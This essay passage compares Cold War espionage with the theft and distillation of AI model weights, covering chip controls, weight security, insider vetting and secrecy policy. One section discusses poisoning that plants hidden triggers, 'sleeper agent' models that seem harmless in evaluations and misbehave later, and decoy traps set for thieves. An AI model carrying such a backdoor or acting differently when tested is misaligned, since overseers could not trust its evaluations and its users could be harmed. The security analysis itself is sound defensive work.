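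Running a stolen model takes computers, and American export controls cover the best AI chips. The controls would limit how many people could use the model but probably wouldn't prevent its use altogether. A team of government hackers would need far fewer chips than a company with millions of customers. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion weights, so at least one Chinese company can already run very large models. Chinese companies have also smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips, according to Lohn.

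Chip controls may even make theft more attractive. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, which stealing the weights avoids. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese developers could use stolen models to get around the chip controls. Distillation is less effective for this because it still needs a good deal of computing on a large scale, as IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes.

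### How long a stolen model stays useful

American radar documents reportedly saved Soviet designers five years. A stolen AI model would lose its value much sooner. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, the same ability would take an eighth of the computing power after two years and less than a hundredth after five. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American ones, so a theft might gain China only about six months in general ability.

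The gain could be larger in a particular skill. In July 2026 British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's browser. It did not exploit any of them fully enough to run code of its choice, whereas the best closed models did so with about 20. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that ordinary customers would not have got such results, because the testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards. A thief running the weights without those safeguards would get them. The gap has probably narrowed since, as Chinese developers have kept releasing stronger models.

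An AI model can be worth stealing even if it will soon be outdated. The Soviet Union routinely took five to ten years to get stolen technology into a weapon, but hackers could use a stolen model within days. Some of the security flaws it found would stay useful until someone fixed them, even after better models appeared.

A model's short useful life helps the defender in one respect. The Pentagon had to protect a radar design for as long as the aircraft flew. If an AI developer keeps its weights safe for a year, much of what a thief wanted may be available elsewhere by then, though the developer has to protect every new model in the same way.

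*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of Soviet atomic spying, finds that espionage probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that Moscow could have built it within a few years without spying. It also suggests that spying will matter less for AI if progress comes mainly from using more computing. That seems right for stolen research ideas, which are of little use to a country without the computers to apply them. It is less convincing for stolen weights, because the original developer has already done the computing needed to train the model.

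### Guarding one file

CoCom governments had to watch thousands of manufacturers and traders, any of whom could sell Moscow a machine. An AI developer has only one set of weights to protect and can choose where to keep it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) examines what it would take to protect an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It quotes Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report that set out five security levels, as saying that most work at an AI company does not require read access to the full model's weights. The strictest rules would therefore affect only small groups.

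Every group of computers that runs the model needs a copy of the file, so a popular model exists in many places. Nevo also knew of no reliable way to connect a model to the internet while ensuring that nobody could extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. A model that a developer uses only internally is easier to protect in both respects.

The other weakness is that a single security failure is enough to lose the model, because someone who copied a complete set of weights would not have to come back. Bell, by contrast, had to hand over more than 20 reports, and each delivery gave someone another chance to notice the spying.

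### Would releasing the model be safer?

The distillation campaigns suggest that a developer could not avoid theft by selling a model, even if withholding it pushes states towards stealing it. The campaigns targeted capable models that were already on general sale. The American developers did refuse to serve China, but the Chinese companies evidently wanted to copy the models' skills.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival can get half of a released model's value by distilling it and also has a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights. The rival then gets 55 percent of the value on average, because it gets all of the value one time in ten and half of it otherwise. If the developer withholds the model, the rival gets nothing unless it steals the weights, so withholding leaves the rival worse off on average as long as the chance of theft stays below 55 percent.

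Nothing in the Soviet cases suggests that a restriction alone would raise the chance of theft that much. But the chance also depends on how well the developer guards the weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly could not keep out a determined state. A developer that withholds a model but protects it badly could lose more to a rival through theft than it would have lost through distillation. The case for withholding is even weaker for hacking skills if the released model's safeguards work, because a distiller would then learn much less than half of those skills.

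The Soviet Union's lack of a supercomputer is the best Cold War evidence that denial can hold for years. *Superintelligence Strategy (2025)* cites the related precedent of export controls on materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to argue that governments can also keep AI chips from dangerous groups. Both comparisons suit chips better than model weights. A supercomputer was a large machine with a known owner, who would have noticed if it disappeared, whereas a thief can copy weights without removing the original.

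Woodward and Rogoyski draw on other precedents. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the controls failed because people could copy and share the software at almost no cost. Europe, Russia and China paid for their own satellite navigation systems because the United States controlled GPS and could deny them the signal.

GPS may be the closer parallel for a model that customers use over the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that CoCom restricted machines and blueprints, while the American order of June 2026 restricted access to a running service. Lewis argues in *H200* that heavy-handed export controls since the 1980s have often backfired, partly because other countries developed substitutes. If they are right, withholding models will lead to more independent development as well as more theft.

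*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) raises a different objection, that very good security could be dangerous. It considers an American government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rivals may keep pace with the project by spying on it, and if security prevents that, they may use force to stop it. The Soviet record is little help in judging this risk because, although Moscow responded to embargoes with smuggling and espionage, no embargoed computer threatened to overturn the balance of power by itself.

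### Altered products and altered models

NSA, CISA and FBI advise altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, which is the closest AI equivalent to the altered products that Weiss proposed. Developers may already do something similar. Lohn mentioned that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models that tried to copy the company's product.

A distiller can defend itself better than a Soviet factory manager could. It can ask the same question through several accounts, compare the answers and discard any that look wrong. If it misses some wrong answers, it loses an expensive training run but does not wreck a plant.

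Stolen weights are also easier to test than a stolen turbine, at least for ordinary faults. A Soviet engineer with only one turbine could not run it until it broke, because he would have none left to install. A thief with a model's weights can make a spare copy, test it on thousands of problems and compare its scores with those the developer has published.

A thief could be fairly sure that a stolen model was capable without being sure that it was safe to use, because it might contain deliberate traps and nobody can test a model on every possible prompt. Lohn cited research showing that as few as 250 documents in a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger, and The Cipher Brief describes experimental "sleeper agent" models that seemed harmless in evaluations but misbehaved later.

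To set such a trap, the developer could put the trigger in its real model, but that would endanger its own customers. It could instead leave a decoy for thieves to find, but a decoy good enough to fool them would give away real abilities. The CIA's altered products had the same drawback.

The trap's effect would also depend on what the thief did with the model. Hackers can try an attack on their own test computer, so they would soon notice if the model gave them attacks that didn't work. Flaws it added to Chinese military software would be harder to spot. Lohn thinks Chinese officials already worry about hidden triggers in foreign models, which may keep them from using a stolen one for such work even if nobody has tampered with it.

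### What developers can do

A developer should have its security in place before it announces a model, because foreign services learn from the announcement what to look for. Outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. A developer also can't wait to prepare until it discovers that a new model is dangerous. Arnold (2025) points out in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months. The protection has to cover the computers used to train the model.

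Advance notice of a restriction can also weaken it. Lind and Mastanduno describe how Washington announced limits on chip-making equipment before its partners did, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile. A developer that announces it will soon close a model to most customers would give distillers the same opportunity.

It is harder to decide how much AI developers should disclose. Arnold has written extensively about the harm of excessive government secrecy, but he thinks transparency cannot protect AI companies from spies. He proposes more secrecy for riskier models. Developers of low-risk models would disclose little and face no regulation. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to report safety tests but keep the weights and new methods secret. The government would treat the most dangerous models as state secrets.

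The Cipher Brief warns of the opposite failure, in which Chinese hackers know more about America's internal models than American officials do. Keeping a model secret from everyone would make that more likely and would prevent outsiders from checking the developer's safety claims. It seems better to publish what the model can do and what risks it poses, since rivals can guess much of that. The developer could withhold details that mainly help a thief, such as who has access and where the copies are, and share them with the government in confidence.

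Access inside the company matters at least as much. *AI Security Priorities (2026)* ranks insiders among the greatest risks for the theft of weights. It considers ordinary commercial background checks inadequate and suggests vetting similar to a government security clearance. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get American technology jobs, and an American court has since convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer. After the contractor Edward Snowden leaked secret files in 2013, the National Security Agency required two people to approve risky tasks and monitored employees' computer use for anything unusual, according to AI Frontiers.

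Barring foreigners would be a poor substitute. A Lawfare article reports that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad, so a ban would stop many engineers from working on their own companies' models. The US government seems to have recognised this problem in June 2026, when it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos two weeks after imposing it. A nationality rule would not have stopped Bell either, since he was an American with money troubles who was recruited by a neighbour. A company is more likely to notice money troubles if it keeps checking employees after hiring them.

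Even good internal checks may miss a careful spy. Informants in the Soviet bloc exposed both Bell and Line X, and an AI developer has no such sources of its own. It needs intelligence agencies to warn it that a foreign service is trying to obtain one of its models, early enough for it to move the weights or cut off access.
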